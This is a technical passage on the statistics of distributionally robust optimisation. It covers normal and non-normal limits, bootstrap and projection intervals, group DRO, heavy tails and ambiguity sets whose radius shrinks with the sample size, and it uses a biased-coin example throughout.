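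Portfolio problems often have another source of noise, because the analyst also estimates a constraint, such as the one on expected return. To account for this, Zhou and Yuan border the Hessian with the gradients of the constraints and add the sampling error of the estimated mean to the scores. The limit is still normal if all the constraints are equalities.

Cressie–Read balls with $k$ above 2 lie between chi-square and average value at risk. Their curvature factor $\kappa=L^{2-k}$ grows as the weight falls. At $k=3$ it equals $1/L$, so an observation just above the threshold with weight 0.01 counts a hundred times as much in $\hat A$ as an observation with weight 1. If the loss has a positive, bounded density near the threshold, the expectation of $\kappa$ is finite, but the variance of $\kappa$ is finite only for $k<3$. When $k\ge 3$, a few observations near the threshold can dominate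 the Hessian estimate.

The consistency argument also has a gap for $k>2$. The usual proof requires sample averages to be uniformly close to their expectations near the optimum. This fails here because the average of $\kappa$ goes to infinity whenever the threshold approaches an observation from below, so a proof would have to show that $\hat\tau$ rarely comes that close to an observation. A practical remedy is to replace the second derivatives with difference quotients of the average gradient, using a step that acts as a bandwidth and shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

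### The bootstrap

The bootstrap does not require the Hessian. The analyst draws $n$ observations from the sample with replacement, re-solves the robust problem, and repeats this $B$ times. The standard deviation of the $B$ estimates is the standard error. Each repetition must refit $\lambda$ and $\eta$ along with $\theta$, because holding them or the weights at their original values reproduces the incorrect rows of the table. For the coin, a resample is 400 new tosses with heads probability $\hat p$. When $\hat p=0.2$, the standard deviation of the refitted estimates is close to 0.0275.

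Statisticians who work with quantiles and expected shortfall have faced the density problem for longer, and many of them use resampling. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) describes two parts of the covariance matrix as hard to estimate, the density at the quantile and the conditional variance of the losses beyond it, and estimates the matrix both directly and by the bootstrap. *Inference for Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression* (2022) also describes the conditional variance as difficult to estimate accurately and suggests the bootstrap as an alternative. *An efficient hybrid approach of quantile and expectile regression* (2025) studies a mixture of the two regressions, whose covariance also depends on the error density, and uses the bootstrap in all its numerical examples.

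A common variant, the random-weighting bootstrap, keeps all observations and multiplies each one's contribution to the objective by a random positive number with mean and variance one. It suits regression with sparse categories because every category stays in the sample. *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model* (2026) uses it to improve the small-sample behaviour of intervals for expected shortfall at the 10% level.

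The repetitions take a lot of computing time because $B$ is typically several hundred and each one requires a full optimisation. Every refit must also meet the solver's tolerance condition, because solver error adds to the spread of the estimates.

The ordinary bootstrap can also fail when the limit is irregular. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (2016) reports that it is inconsistent for a quantile when the density there is not regular, whereas subsampling, which draws smaller samples, works. For the expected shortfall, the paper's simulations suggest that the ordinary bootstrap remains consistent even then. The worst-case risk is therefore easier to bootstrap than the minimiser $\hat\theta_n$, which depends on the curvature at the threshold as a quantile depends on the density. The simulations do not support using the bootstrap for $\hat\theta_n$ when the density looks irregular.

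## When does the normal limit fail?

Keep the coin and the chi-square ball with $c=0.5$, and let the heads probability $p$ grow from 0.2. The robust target $p+0.5\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows with it until it reaches one half, at

$$p_0=\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{0.2}\big)\approx0.276.$$

From there to $1-p_0\approx0.724$ the target stays at one half, and beyond that it rises again. Write $T(p)$ for this function. The plug-in estimate is $T(\hat p)$, so its error in large samples depends on the shape of $T$ next to the true $p$. Below 0.276 the function is smooth and the limit is normal. At $p_0$ itself, $T$ has slope 1.25 on the left and slope 0 on the right, so

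$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\tfrac12)\;\to\;\min(Z,0),\qquad Z\sim N(0,\,0.3125).$$

Half of all large samples then give an estimate of exactly one half. The other half fall short, by $0.45/\sqrt n$ on average.

For $p$ between 0.276 and 0.724, the probability that the estimate equals one half tends to 1. With 400 tosses it is about 85% at $p=0.3$ and 99.9% at $p=0.35$. This happens because the worst-case risk has a corner at $\theta=1/2$. At $p=0.35$ the ball contains every coin with probability from 0.11 to 0.59, and the risk has slope $-0.09$ just to the left of one half and $0.39$ just to the right. Sampling noise changes these slopes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. Once the change is too small to reverse the sign of either slope, the minimum stays at one half.

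Both cases violate the assumption in Duchi and Namkoong's Theorem 11 that keeps $\lambda^*$ positive. At $\theta=1/2$ the loss is $1/8$ on both heads and tails, so $\lambda^*=0$ and $\eta^*=1/8$. The dual variables are still unique, but the dual objective divides by $\lambda$ and has no Hessian at $\lambda=0$. The fair coin lies inside the ball when $p$ is strictly between 0.276 and 0.724, but at $p_0$ it lies on the edge, and the left arm of the corner flattens into a parabola.

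Inference is less reliable for a coin with $p$ just below $p_0$ than for one with $p$ exactly at $p_0$. Suppose $p=0.27$, so that the target is 0.492, and toss the coin 400 times. In about 39% of samples the estimate is exactly one half, $\hat\lambda_n$ is zero and the sandwich formula requires dividing by zero. If the analyst reports a zero-width interval at one half in those samples and the usual interval in the rest, the reported interval contains 0.492 in only about 58% of samples, even though every assumption of the theorem holds at this $p$.

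### Corners and jumps in curvature

Other distributions and divergences can also make the estimate stick. A common cause is a divergence function with a kink or a linear stretch, which makes the worst-case weight jump as the loss crosses a threshold instead of growing steadily. Total variation, for example, has $f(t)=|t-1|/2$, with a kink at 1. In a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ restricted to reweightings, the worst case moves probability $\rho$ from the smallest losses to the largest one.

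When this ball is used to estimate the centre of a uniform distribution on $[\mu-1,\mu+1]$ with squared loss, the largest loss at $\theta$ is $\tfrac12(1+|\theta-\mu|)^2$, which has a corner at $\mu$. In a sample, the corner is midway between the smallest and largest observations, and the estimate equals that midpoint with probability tending to 1. Its error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and $n(\hat\theta_n-\mu)$ has a Laplace limit. With 400 observations, the standard deviation is 0.0035, against 0.029 for the sample mean. This accuracy comes entirely from the uniform density's abrupt drop to zero at its endpoints, so it should not be expected in general.

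Average value at risk has a similar jump in its weights, from 0 to $1/(1-\alpha)$ at the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss. The jump is smoothed out if the loss has a density, but if the loss equals the quantile with positive probability, the dual objective has a corner. The norm penalty that some Wasserstein balls produce has a corner at zero, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

For chi-square, probability mass at the threshold has a milder effect, because the weight $(Z-\tau)_+/\lambda$ is continuous and only its slope jumps. For example, suppose an observation equals 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, under squared loss and a chi-square ball of radius $\rho=11/70\approx0.157$. The robust target is 0.8, and the worst-case weights are $6/7$, 0 and 2. The outcome 1 has weight zero because its loss equals the threshold, and a small change in the sample can move that loss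 to either side of the threshold.

The worst-case risk then has two curvatures at its minimum. If the outcome 1 counts as above the threshold, the curvature is 2.04, and the sandwich formula gives a limiting standard deviation of 0.58. If it counts as below, the curvature is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.19. The actual limit of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n-\theta^*)$ is the larger of two normal variables with these standard deviations and correlation 0.99. The estimate therefore overshoots by about twice as much as it undershoots, and at 400 observations it is too high by 0.012 on average. A plug-in formula uses only one of the two curvatures, and which one it uses depends on the sample.

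### Several minimisers

Suppose the loss is not convex and two separate parameters, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, attain the lowest worst-case risk. Their sample risks differ by a random amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and each is about equally likely to be the lower one. The estimate is therefore near $\theta_a$ in about half of all samples and near $\theta_b$ in the rest, so an interval around it contains $\theta_a$ at most about half the time.

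The interval has better coverage if it only needs to contain whichever minimiser is nearby. When the risk is smooth and curved around both points, one interval would cover $\theta_a$ 95% of the time and another would do the same for $\theta_b$. The chance that either one misses is at most 10%, so coverage of the nearby minimiser is at least 90%. It need not be exactly 95%, because the noise that decides between the two points is generally correlated with the noise in the estimate.

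With a convex loss, the minimisers form a connected set on which the risk is flat. The usual example is a model with two identical covariates. The analyst can report an interval for a prediction that is the same at every minimiser, or add a small penalty that selects one minimiser, though the penalty changes the target.

### Heavy tails

With a chi-square ball and squared loss, the target is well defined when the data have a finite fourth moment, but the normal limit requires a finite eighth moment. Suppose $P(|X|>x)$ falls like $x^{-\nu}$ with $\nu$ between 4 and 8. The score for $\lambda$ grows like $x^4$ and has infinite variance, so its sample average has an error of order $n^{-(1-4/\nu)}$. When $\theta^*$ depends on $\lambda$, as it does for a skewed distribution, the estimate of $\theta^*$ converges at the same rate. At $\nu=6$ the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes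 eight times the data. The limit is a stable law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution that replaces the normal when the variance is infinite.

For the centre of a symmetric distribution, the noise in $\hat\lambda_n$ drops out to leading order, and the remaining term is the weighted gradient, which grows like $x^3$. Slightly more than a finite sixth moment is then enough for a normal limit, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. At $\nu=5$ even the weighted gradient has infinite variance, and the rate is $n^{-2/5}$.

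For such data, an analyst can switch to a Cressie–Read ball with larger $k$. At $k=4$, the moment condition for normality falls from order 8 to order 16/3, which data with $\nu=6$ satisfy. The switch changes the quantity being estimated and also requires a bounded density near the threshold.

### Uniform rates and pointwise limits

For the excess worst-case risk, $R(\hat\theta_n;P_0)-\min_\theta R(\theta;P_0)$, Duchi and Namkoong prove a bound that holds for all distributions at once. With a Cressie–Read ball, $k>1$ and a loss between 0 and $M$, the plug-in estimator's excess is at most of order

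$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds match this rate in $n$. For $k\ge2$ the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and as $k$ approaches 1 it becomes arbitrarily slow.

The loss in this theorem is bounded, so heavy tails in the sense of infinite moments play no part. The slow rate for $k<2$ comes from rare large losses. Let the loss equal $M$ with small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The worst case raises $p$ to a probability $q$, and to leading order

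$$q\approx\big(k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,p^{1/k_*}.$$

If $p=1/n$, about 37% of samples of size $n$ do not contain the large loss. From such a sample, an estimator cannot tell whether the loss is rare or never occurs, and its error is then of order $n^{-1/k_*}$. With $k=3/2$, $\rho=0.125$ and $n=1{,}000$, a loss that adds $0.001M$ to the average risk adds $0.026M$ to the worst-case risk, compared with $0.017M$ for a chi-square ball of the same radius. If the sample grows a thousandfold and the loss becomes a thousand times rarer, its contribution to the worst-case risk falls by a factor of 33 under chi-square but only 12 under $k=3/2$.

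The lower bound for optimisation is compatible with the normal limit because it uses a risk with no curvature around its minimum. If the risk is curved there and $\hat\theta_n$ has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, the excess risk is of order $1/n$, which is faster than the minimax rate for every $k$. The lower bound uses the linear loss $\theta x$ with $\theta$ in $[-M,M]$ and $x$ in $[-1,1]$. The worst-case risk is then a straight line on each side of zero, and its minimiser is at an endpoint or at zero. A tiny change in the distribution can move the minimiser from zero to an endpoint, so a sample that does not reveal the change leads to a bad choice of $\theta$.

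Both results are correct, because the normal limit holds for a fixed distribution, while the minimax rate depends on the worst distribution at each $n$. The same happens with the coin, without any rare events. At 40,000 tosses, the interval for $p=0.27$ has coverage close to 95%. But coverage is now about 60% for a coin with $p=0.2757$, because its target is only a fraction of a standard error below one half.

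The bounds give little information about any particular sample. With $n=10{,}000$, $k=2$, $\rho=0.125$ and a loss between 0 and 1, Duchi and Namkoong's inequality gives an upper bound on the excess risk of at least 34, rising with the confidence level, although the excess risk cannot exceed 1. The constants are large because the inequality covers every bounded loss, and they make it unusable for constructing intervals at ordinary sample sizes.

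### Intervals near a corner

A natural fix is to replace the normal limit with the correct one. The directional delta method gives this limit for estimators of the form $T(\hat p)$, where $T$ has one-sided slopes that may differ by direction. If $\sqrt n(\hat p-p)$ converges to $W$, then $\sqrt n\,(T(\hat p)-T(p))$ converges to $T'_p(W)$, where $T'_p(h)$ is the rate of change of $T$ in the direction $h$. At a smooth point, $T'_p$ is linear and the limit is normal. At $p_0$, $T'_{p_0}(h)=\min(1.25h,\,0)$, which gives the limit found above.

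The analyst doesn't know whether $p$ is at the corner, so the method needs a rule, such as treating $p$ as $p_0$ whenever $\hat p$ is within $n^{-1/3}$ of it. For any fixed coin, this rule gives the right limit once $n$ is large enough. But the limit at the corner, $\min(Z,0)$, is never positive, so an interval built from it starts at the estimate and extends only upwards. If $p$ is slightly below $p_0$, the estimate exceeds the target in half of samples, and the interval then lies entirely above the target. Coverage drops to about 47%, which is worse than ignoring the corner.

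Resampling has the same problem. At $p_0$ the ordinary bootstrap draws new samples from a coin with probability $\hat p$, which lies above $p_0$ in some samples and below it in others by about one standard error. After 120 heads in 400 tosses, about 85% of the resampled estimates equal one half, while after 100 heads only about 11% do. The bootstrap distribution therefore depends on the random error in the original sample, even for very large $n$. Subsampling, which uses small samples of size $m$, solves this at $p_0$. But errors in the small samples are of order $1/\sqrt m$, and on that scale a coin one standard error below $p_0$ is indistinguishable from $p_0$. The interval for such a coin then undercovers for the same reason as with the directional delta method.

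A projected confidence set can be built without knowing the limit. The analyst builds an ordinary confidence interval for $p$, where the usual asymptotics hold, and reports the set of values that $T$ takes on it. Whenever the interval contains the true $p$, the projected set contains $T(p)$, so its coverage is at least that of the interval. With 120 heads in 400 tosses, the interval for $p$ is 0.255 to 0.345, the estimate of $T(p)$ is 0.5, and the projected interval is 0.473 to 0.5. With 80 heads, where the limit is normal, the projected interval is 0.344 to 0.453, almost the same as the sandwich interval of 0.346 to 0.454.

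The coin is a favourable case because its distribution has a single unknown. If the target depends on $m$ unknown quantities, the analyst needs a joint confidence region for all of them, and the projected interval is wider than necessary. For a smooth target, its half-width grows from 1.96 standard errors with one unknown to 2.45 with two, 3.33 with five and 4.28 with ten. It is therefore better to project only over the part of the problem that causes the irregularity.

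### Known groups

Analysts often know which hospital, laboratory or region each record comes from. They can then guard against every mixture of the $L$ known groups instead of a ball around the pooled data. The expected loss is linear in the mixing weights $\gamma$, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on a group with the highest risk:

$$R(\theta)=\max_{\gamma}\sum_{l=1}^L\gamma_l R_l(\theta)=\max_{l}R_l(\theta).$$

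Group DRO minimizes the largest of the group risks. This maximum has a corner wherever the group with the largest risk changes, and the minimum usually lies on such a corner, with two or more groups tied. If every tied group has positive weight, the estimate still has a normal limit, because it solves a set of smooth equations in which the tied risks are equal and the weighted gradients sum to zero. Normality fails when a tied group has weight exactly zero.

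The normal limit fails in an example with squared loss and two normal groups of $n$ observations each. Group 1 has mean 0 and variance 2, and group 2 has mean 1 and variance 1. The larger of the two risks is smallest at $\theta=0$, where both groups have risk 2. Group 1's own risk is also smallest there, so group 2 has no weight. In large samples, the estimate would be group 1's sample mean if group 1 had slightly higher variance, and the point where the two sample risk curves cross if it had slightly lower variance. Each of these has a normal limit, but at the tie the estimate is the larger of the two. Multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, it converges to $\max(Z_1,Z_2)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 2 and 3.5. This limit has mean 0.94, so with 400 observations per group the estimate is too high by about 0.047 on average, which is about two thirds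 of its standard deviation.

The bootstrap also fails under ties when the analyst estimates the worst-group risk itself at a fixed $\theta$. The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, and resampling adds further upward bias. Suppose $L$ independent groups tie for the highest risk, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resampled maxima. In large samples, the chance that a resampled maximum falls below the true value, given the data, has the distribution of a product of $L$ independent uniform variables on $[0,1]$. The interval therefore covers the true value 88% of the time for two tied groups and 31% for five.

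Inference for group-robust regression has developed around the maximin effect, which measures each group's loss relative to predicting zero. Its loss is $(Y-X^\top\beta)^2-Y^2$, so a group doesn't dominate merely because its outcomes are noisy. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, shows that the solution is a weighted average $\sum_l\gamma_l b^{(l)}$ of the groups' coefficient vectors, namely the one closest to the origin. With a single covariate it is the smaller coefficient if two groups agree in sign, and zero if they disagree. For two groups the weight on the first is

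$$\gamma_1=\frac{\Gamma_{22}-\Gamma_{12}}{\Gamma_{11}+\Gamma_{22}-2\Gamma_{12}}\quad\text{cut off at 0 and 1},\qquad \Gamma_{lk}=b^{(l)\top}\Sigma\, b^{(k)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the covariates in the target population. Two things can go wrong with the estimate of this weight. If the true weight is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of 0 or 1, the cut-off turns the distribution of the estimate into a mixture of a continuous part and a point mass. If the two groups have similar coefficients, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in $\Gamma$ become large errors in the weight.

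*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) derives confidence regions from a normal limit by the delta method. It assumes that every group on the hyperplane through the maximin effect and perpendicular to it has nonzero weight in the average, which excludes a tied group with zero weight.

Guo drops the normality assumption and projects over the weights alone. The method draws 500 perturbed versions of $\hat\Gamma$ from a normal distribution slightly wider than its estimated sampling distribution, discards the extreme draws, and computes the weights for each remaining draw. It then builds an ordinary interval for each set of weights, treating the weights as known, and reports the union of the intervals. With enough draws, one of the perturbations almost cancels the original estimation error, so its weights are nearly the true ones and its interval has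 nearly the right coverage. The method takes the union because we can't tell which draw that is. In the limit, the coverage is at least 95% minus an allowance for the discarded draws, which is one percentage point by default.

Guo compared this interval with a normal interval in ten simulated designs, with 500 runs each. The normal interval had an unfair advantage because it used the true standard error, computed from the simulations.

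| Design | Normal interval: coverage | Union of intervals: coverage | Length of union relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight near the boundary and similar groups (6 designs) | 70–82% | 96–98% | 1.5–1.7 |
| Weight near the boundary only (3 designs) | 76–85% | 98–99% | 1.8–2.0 |
| Neither (1 design) | 94% | 99% | 1.35 |

Because the normal interval used the correct standard error, its failure must come from the shape and bias of the estimator's distribution. In one of the designs with a boundary weight, Guo traces the failure to the cut-off at zero, which biases the estimate by about as much as its standard error. Guo also reports that subsampling and the bootstrap with smaller resamples failed in these settings. The union overcovers even in the regular design, where its 35% extra length has no benefit.

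When groups are nearly identical, a ridge penalty $\delta\|\gamma\|^2$ stabilises the weights $\gamma$. In a design with two almost equal groups, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 2 cut the length of the confidence interval by about half. The shorter interval is for the penalised effect, which differs from the unpenalised effect and has a somewhat lower worst-case reward.

The weights have a formula under squared loss but not in classification. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to classifiers that predict one of several categories in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*. They assume labelled data from several sources but only unlabelled data from the target population. The ambiguity set contains distributions that combine the target's covariate distribution with a mixture of the sources' conditional label distributions.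 To find plausible weights, they replace the curved part of the risk with a quadratic approximation around the estimate, then repeatedly perturb the estimated associations between labels and covariates, solving for the weights each time. They refit the classifier for each set of weights and take the union of the resulting confidence intervals.

Two sets of simulations vary the difficulty in steps. The first has two sources, 20 covariates and a binary label, and raises one coefficient in one source by up to 4, which pushes the weight towards the boundary. The second has four sources and four categories, and varies how similar the sources are. Guo and colleagues compare their union interval with a normal interval that uses the true standard error, a bootstrap interval from 500 resamples, and an idealised interval that uses the true bias. All four reach 95% coverage when the problem is regular.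 As the coefficient grows or the sources become more similar, the coverage of the normal and bootstrap intervals falls below 95%, while the union interval keeps its coverage and is about as long as the idealised one.

Guo and colleagues call their intervals uniformly valid, but their theorem requires that the sources not become alike too quickly as $n$ grows. The smallest singular value of the matrix of associations, which measures how distinct the sources are, must stay well above $n^{-1/16}$. At 10,000 observations per source, this bound is 0.56, while sampling error is of order 0.01. Sources that differ by several standard errors can therefore still be too similar for the theorem, and identical sources are excluded. The number of unlabelled observations must also be much larger than the number of labelled ones.

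### Models that grow with the sample

All the limits so far keep the number of parameters $d$ fixed. In modern models, $d$ is often comparable to the sample size, and the errors that the usual expansion neglects may then add up. Results for this regime mostly bound the error.

For f-divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample inequality still holds as $d$ grows. If the loss changes with $\theta$ at a bounded rate over a bounded parameter set, then for $k\ge2$ the excess worst-case risk is at most of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. They leave open the best possible dependence on $d$.

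In group-robust classification, even the convergence rate is hard to prove. Guo and colleagues first obtain an error of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$, because several sets of weights may be equally bad for the same classifier and the distance between such sets is hard to control. By comparing the problem with its quadratic approximation, they improve this to $\sqrt{d/n}$, the usual rate for $d$ parameters. The proof requires $n$ to be much larger than $d^3$, so a model with 100 covariates needs far more than a million observations per source. The proof needs this condition, but their simulated errors with 20 covariates already follow the root-n curve between 200 and 2,000 observations. They prove the coverage of their intervals for fixed $d$ and say that the analysis extends to growing $d$ with heavier notation.

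Sparse linear regression is the exception where intervals exist with more covariates than observations. Guo's simulations include 500 covariates with 200 observations per group. The lasso, which adds a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, gives a first estimate for each group, but this estimate is biased towards zero and not normally distributed. A correction computed from the residuals removes most of the bias, and the corrected estimate of any chosen linear combination of coefficients is approximately normal. The union of intervals then accounts for the error in estimating the group weights. The theory assumes that only a few coefficients matter in each group, and it gives an interval for one combination at a time, such as a single coefficient or a prediction.

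Convergence rates become slow when neural networks estimate an unknown regression function. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. For a function with smoothness $\alpha$ and $d$ covariates, the bound is of order $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$ up to logarithms, and $n^{-2\alpha/(2d+5\alpha)}$ for squared loss. With ten covariates and $\alpha=2$, these are $n^{-1/13}$ and $n^{-2/15}$, so halving the bound takes about 8,000 times as much data in general and 180 times as much for squared loss.

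The result also bounds the ordinary excess risk under any distribution within the ball, for losses with a bounded rate of change. It adds a term equal to $4\delta$ times the loss's maximum rate of change, where $\delta$ is the ball's radius. If the radius is fixed, this term does not shrink as the sample grows.

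## What changes when the ambiguity set shrinks as the sample grows?

An analyst who uses the ball only to correct for sampling error lets its radius shrink as the sample grows, and the estimator then approaches the average-risk target $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ instead of $\theta^*$. If the radius shrinks too slowly, the estimator still converges to $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, but standard 95% intervals almost never contain $\theta_{\text{avg}}$.

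### A penalty on the average loss

Write $\delta_n$ for the radius at sample size $n$. Blanchet and Shapiro build their theory on an expansion that typically holds when the radius is small. The worst-case risk around the sample is the average loss plus a penalty:

$$R_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;X_i)+\delta_n^{\gamma}\,S(\theta)+\text{remainder}.$$

The exponent $\gamma>0$ and the nonnegative function $S$ depend on the type of ball. The remainder must be small relative to $\delta_n^\gamma$ uniformly in $\theta$, and results about the minimiser require the same expansion for the gradients.

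Now set the gradient to zero and expand around $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, as in the argument for ERM. With $G_n$ for the sample average of the loss gradients at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$,

$$\hat\theta_n-\theta_{\text{avg}}\approx-H^{-1}\big(G_n+\delta_n^\gamma\,\nabla S(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big).$$

$G_n$ is random and of order $1/\sqrt n$, while the penalty term is not random. The estimate's behaviour depends on which is larger.

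| Size of the penalty | Limit |
|---|---|
| Negligible: $\delta_n^\gamma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to N(0,\,H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1})$, as for ERM |
| Critical: $\delta_n^\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to N(-H^{-1}\nabla S,\,H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1})$ |
| Dominant: $\delta_n^\gamma$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ | $\delta_n^{-\gamma}(\hat\theta_n-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to-H^{-1}\nabla S$, a constant |

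At the critical rate, the estimator has the same asymptotic variance as ERM, and only its asymptotic mean shifts. The minimum worst-case risk has the same three regimes. At the critical rate it is too high by about $S(\theta_{\text{avg}})/\sqrt n$, so it can serve as an upper confidence bound.

Blanchet and Shapiro's formula for the limit has the wrong sign on the shift. They describe the estimate through the parameter $\theta(v)$ that minimises the average risk plus a linear term $v^\top\theta$, and they write the derivative of $\theta(v)$ at $v=0$ in the direction $w$ as $H^{-1}w$. The derivative is $-H^{-1}w$, which follows from differentiating the condition that the gradient of the average risk at $\theta(v)$, plus $v$, equals zero. The sign doesn't affect the noise term, because a normal variable with mean zero has the same distribution as its negative, but it does reverse the shift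 caused by the penalty, which should move the estimate towards smaller penalties.

### Smooth divergences

Suppose $f$ has a continuous second derivative near 1 and $f''(1)>0$. A weight of $1+t$ then adds about $f''(1)\,t^2/2$ to the divergence, so a limit of $\delta$ on the divergence allows the weights to change by order $\sqrt\delta$. The expected loss is linear in the weights, so it can also change by order $\sqrt\delta$, which gives $\gamma=1/2$.

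To find $S$, write the weights as $L=1+\sqrt\delta\,\Delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the constraints on the weights become $\mathbb{E}\Delta=0$ and $\mathbb{E}\Delta^2\le2/f''(1)$. The condition that weights are nonnegative becomes $\Delta\ge-1/\sqrt\delta$, which no longer binds if the loss is bounded. The same Cauchy–Schwarz step as for chi-square then gives

$$S(\theta)=\sqrt{2/f''(1)}\;\operatorname{sd}\big(\ell(\theta;X)\big).$$

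The penalty $\sqrt{\delta_n}\,S(\theta)$ is of the same order as the sampling noise when $\delta_n=\beta/n$ for a constant $\beta$. If $f''(1)=1$, as for chi-square, the penalty equals $\sqrt{2\beta/n}$ times the standard deviation of the loss.

KL and every Cressie–Read divergence have $f''(1)=1$. At a fixed radius, the choice among them changes the target and which moments of the data must be finite, but at radius $\beta/n$ they all give the same limit.

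Blanchet and Shapiro prove these results for bounded losses. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, obtain the same expansion of the worst-case risk at radius $\beta/n$ for losses with finite variance, if $f$ has three derivatives near 1. They also assume that the parameter set is compact and that the loss changes with $\theta$ at a rate that has a finite second moment. Finite variance is enough because the largest of $n$ losses then grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Each weight changes by an amount of order (loss)$/\sqrt n$, so even the most extreme observation keeps a weight near 1, and only the shape of $f$ near 1 matters.

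That argument fails when the radius shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. Blanchet and Shapiro warn that the expansion may then break down for KL balls if the loss has heavy tails. Chi-square balls are safer because, with a nonnegative loss such as squared loss, their penalty formula is exact once $\sqrt{2\delta_n}$ is below the standard deviation of the sample losses divided by their mean.

### How far the estimate moves

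The gradient of the standard deviation of the loss is a covariance divided by a standard deviation. For a chi-square ball of radius $\beta/n$ the limit is therefore

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to N\big(-\sqrt{2\beta}\,H^{-1}b,\;H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}\big),\qquad b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\nabla\ell,\,\ell)}{\operatorname{sd}(\ell)},$$

with the loss and its gradient taken at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. Duchi and Namkoong state this theorem in their 2016 paper with the correct sign, but their formula for the mean omits $H^{-1}$. Rescaling the loss exposes the omission. If we double the loss, the robust estimate stays where it was, while $b$ doubles. $H$ doubles too, so $H^{-1}b$ stays the same, as it should. For the coin with loss $(X-\theta)^2$ instead of half that, their formula would give twice the actual shift.

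For a single parameter the standard error is $H^{-1}\operatorname{sd}(\nabla\ell)/\sqrt n$. Dividing the shift by it cancels $H$ and leaves

$$\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{standard error}}\;\to\;-\sqrt{2\beta}\;\operatorname{corr}(\nabla\ell,\,\ell).$$

The shift is at most $\sqrt{2\beta}$ standard errors. It reaches this maximum when the gradient and the loss are perfectly correlated, as they are for a biased coin, because both take only two values.

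The coin example confirms this. For $\hat p$ below one half, the robust estimate is $\hat p+c\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, now with $c=\sqrt{2\beta/n}$. This is $\sqrt{2\beta}$ estimated standard errors above $\hat p$, unless it stops at one half. With the sign that Blanchet and Shapiro print, the estimate would move away from one half.

If the analyst ignores the shift and reports the robust estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the interval for the coin contains $p$ when $|Z+\sqrt{2\beta}|\le1.96$, where $Z$ is standard normal. The table gives the limiting coverage under squared loss for the coin, the mean of an exponential distribution (correlation $-0.71$) and the centre of a symmetric distribution (correlation zero).

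| $2\beta$ | Biased coin | Exponential mean | Symmetric centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| 3.84 | 50% | 72% | 95% |

With 80 heads in 400 tosses, the standard error is 0.02. At $2\beta=1$ the robust estimate is 0.22 and the interval runs from 0.181 to 0.259. About 17% of intervals built this way lie entirely above $p$, and only 0.2% lie below it. At $2\beta=3.84$ the robust estimate is 0.239, which is the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval for $p$. An interval centred there starts at $\hat p$, so it contains $p$ only if $\hat p$ falls below $p$, which happens half the time.

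Collecting more data doesn't make the shift small relative to the standard error, because both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The shift also raises the expected excess risk. In large samples, $n$ times this risk is $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$ for ERM, and the shift adds $\beta\,b^\top H^{-1}b$. For the coin with $2\beta=1$, this doubles the expected excess risk.

An analyst can estimate the shift and subtract it. For the coin this gives $\hat p$, and in general it gives the ERM estimate, up to an error that is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. The corrected interval is calibrated, but it is essentially the same as the ERM interval.

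### A radius that shrinks too slowly

For the coin with $p=0.2$, setting $\delta_n=1/\sqrt n$ makes the penalty dominate the sampling error. The robust estimate still converges to 0.2, falling from about 0.326 at 400 tosses to about 0.24 at 40,000. But the standard error shrinks faster than the gap, so the estimate is 6.3 standard errors too high at 400 tosses and 20 at 40,000. A confidence interval around the estimate therefore almost never contains 0.2 at either sample size.

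In large samples, the interval contains the minimiser of the population worst-case risk with radius $\delta_n$ about 95% of the time. Here that minimiser is $p+\sqrt{2\delta_n}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which changes with $n$. If an analyst reports the interval as one for $p$, its width is right but its centre is too high by about $\sqrt{2\delta_n}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

### Estimates that do not shift, and estimates that stick

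The shift disappears when the loss and its gradient are uncorrelated at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. By the earlier mirror-image argument, this holds when estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution, so the robust estimate has the same limiting distribution as the sample mean. For standard normal data, the robust estimate's limiting variance is 1, compared with 1.26 at a fixed radius with $c=0.5$.

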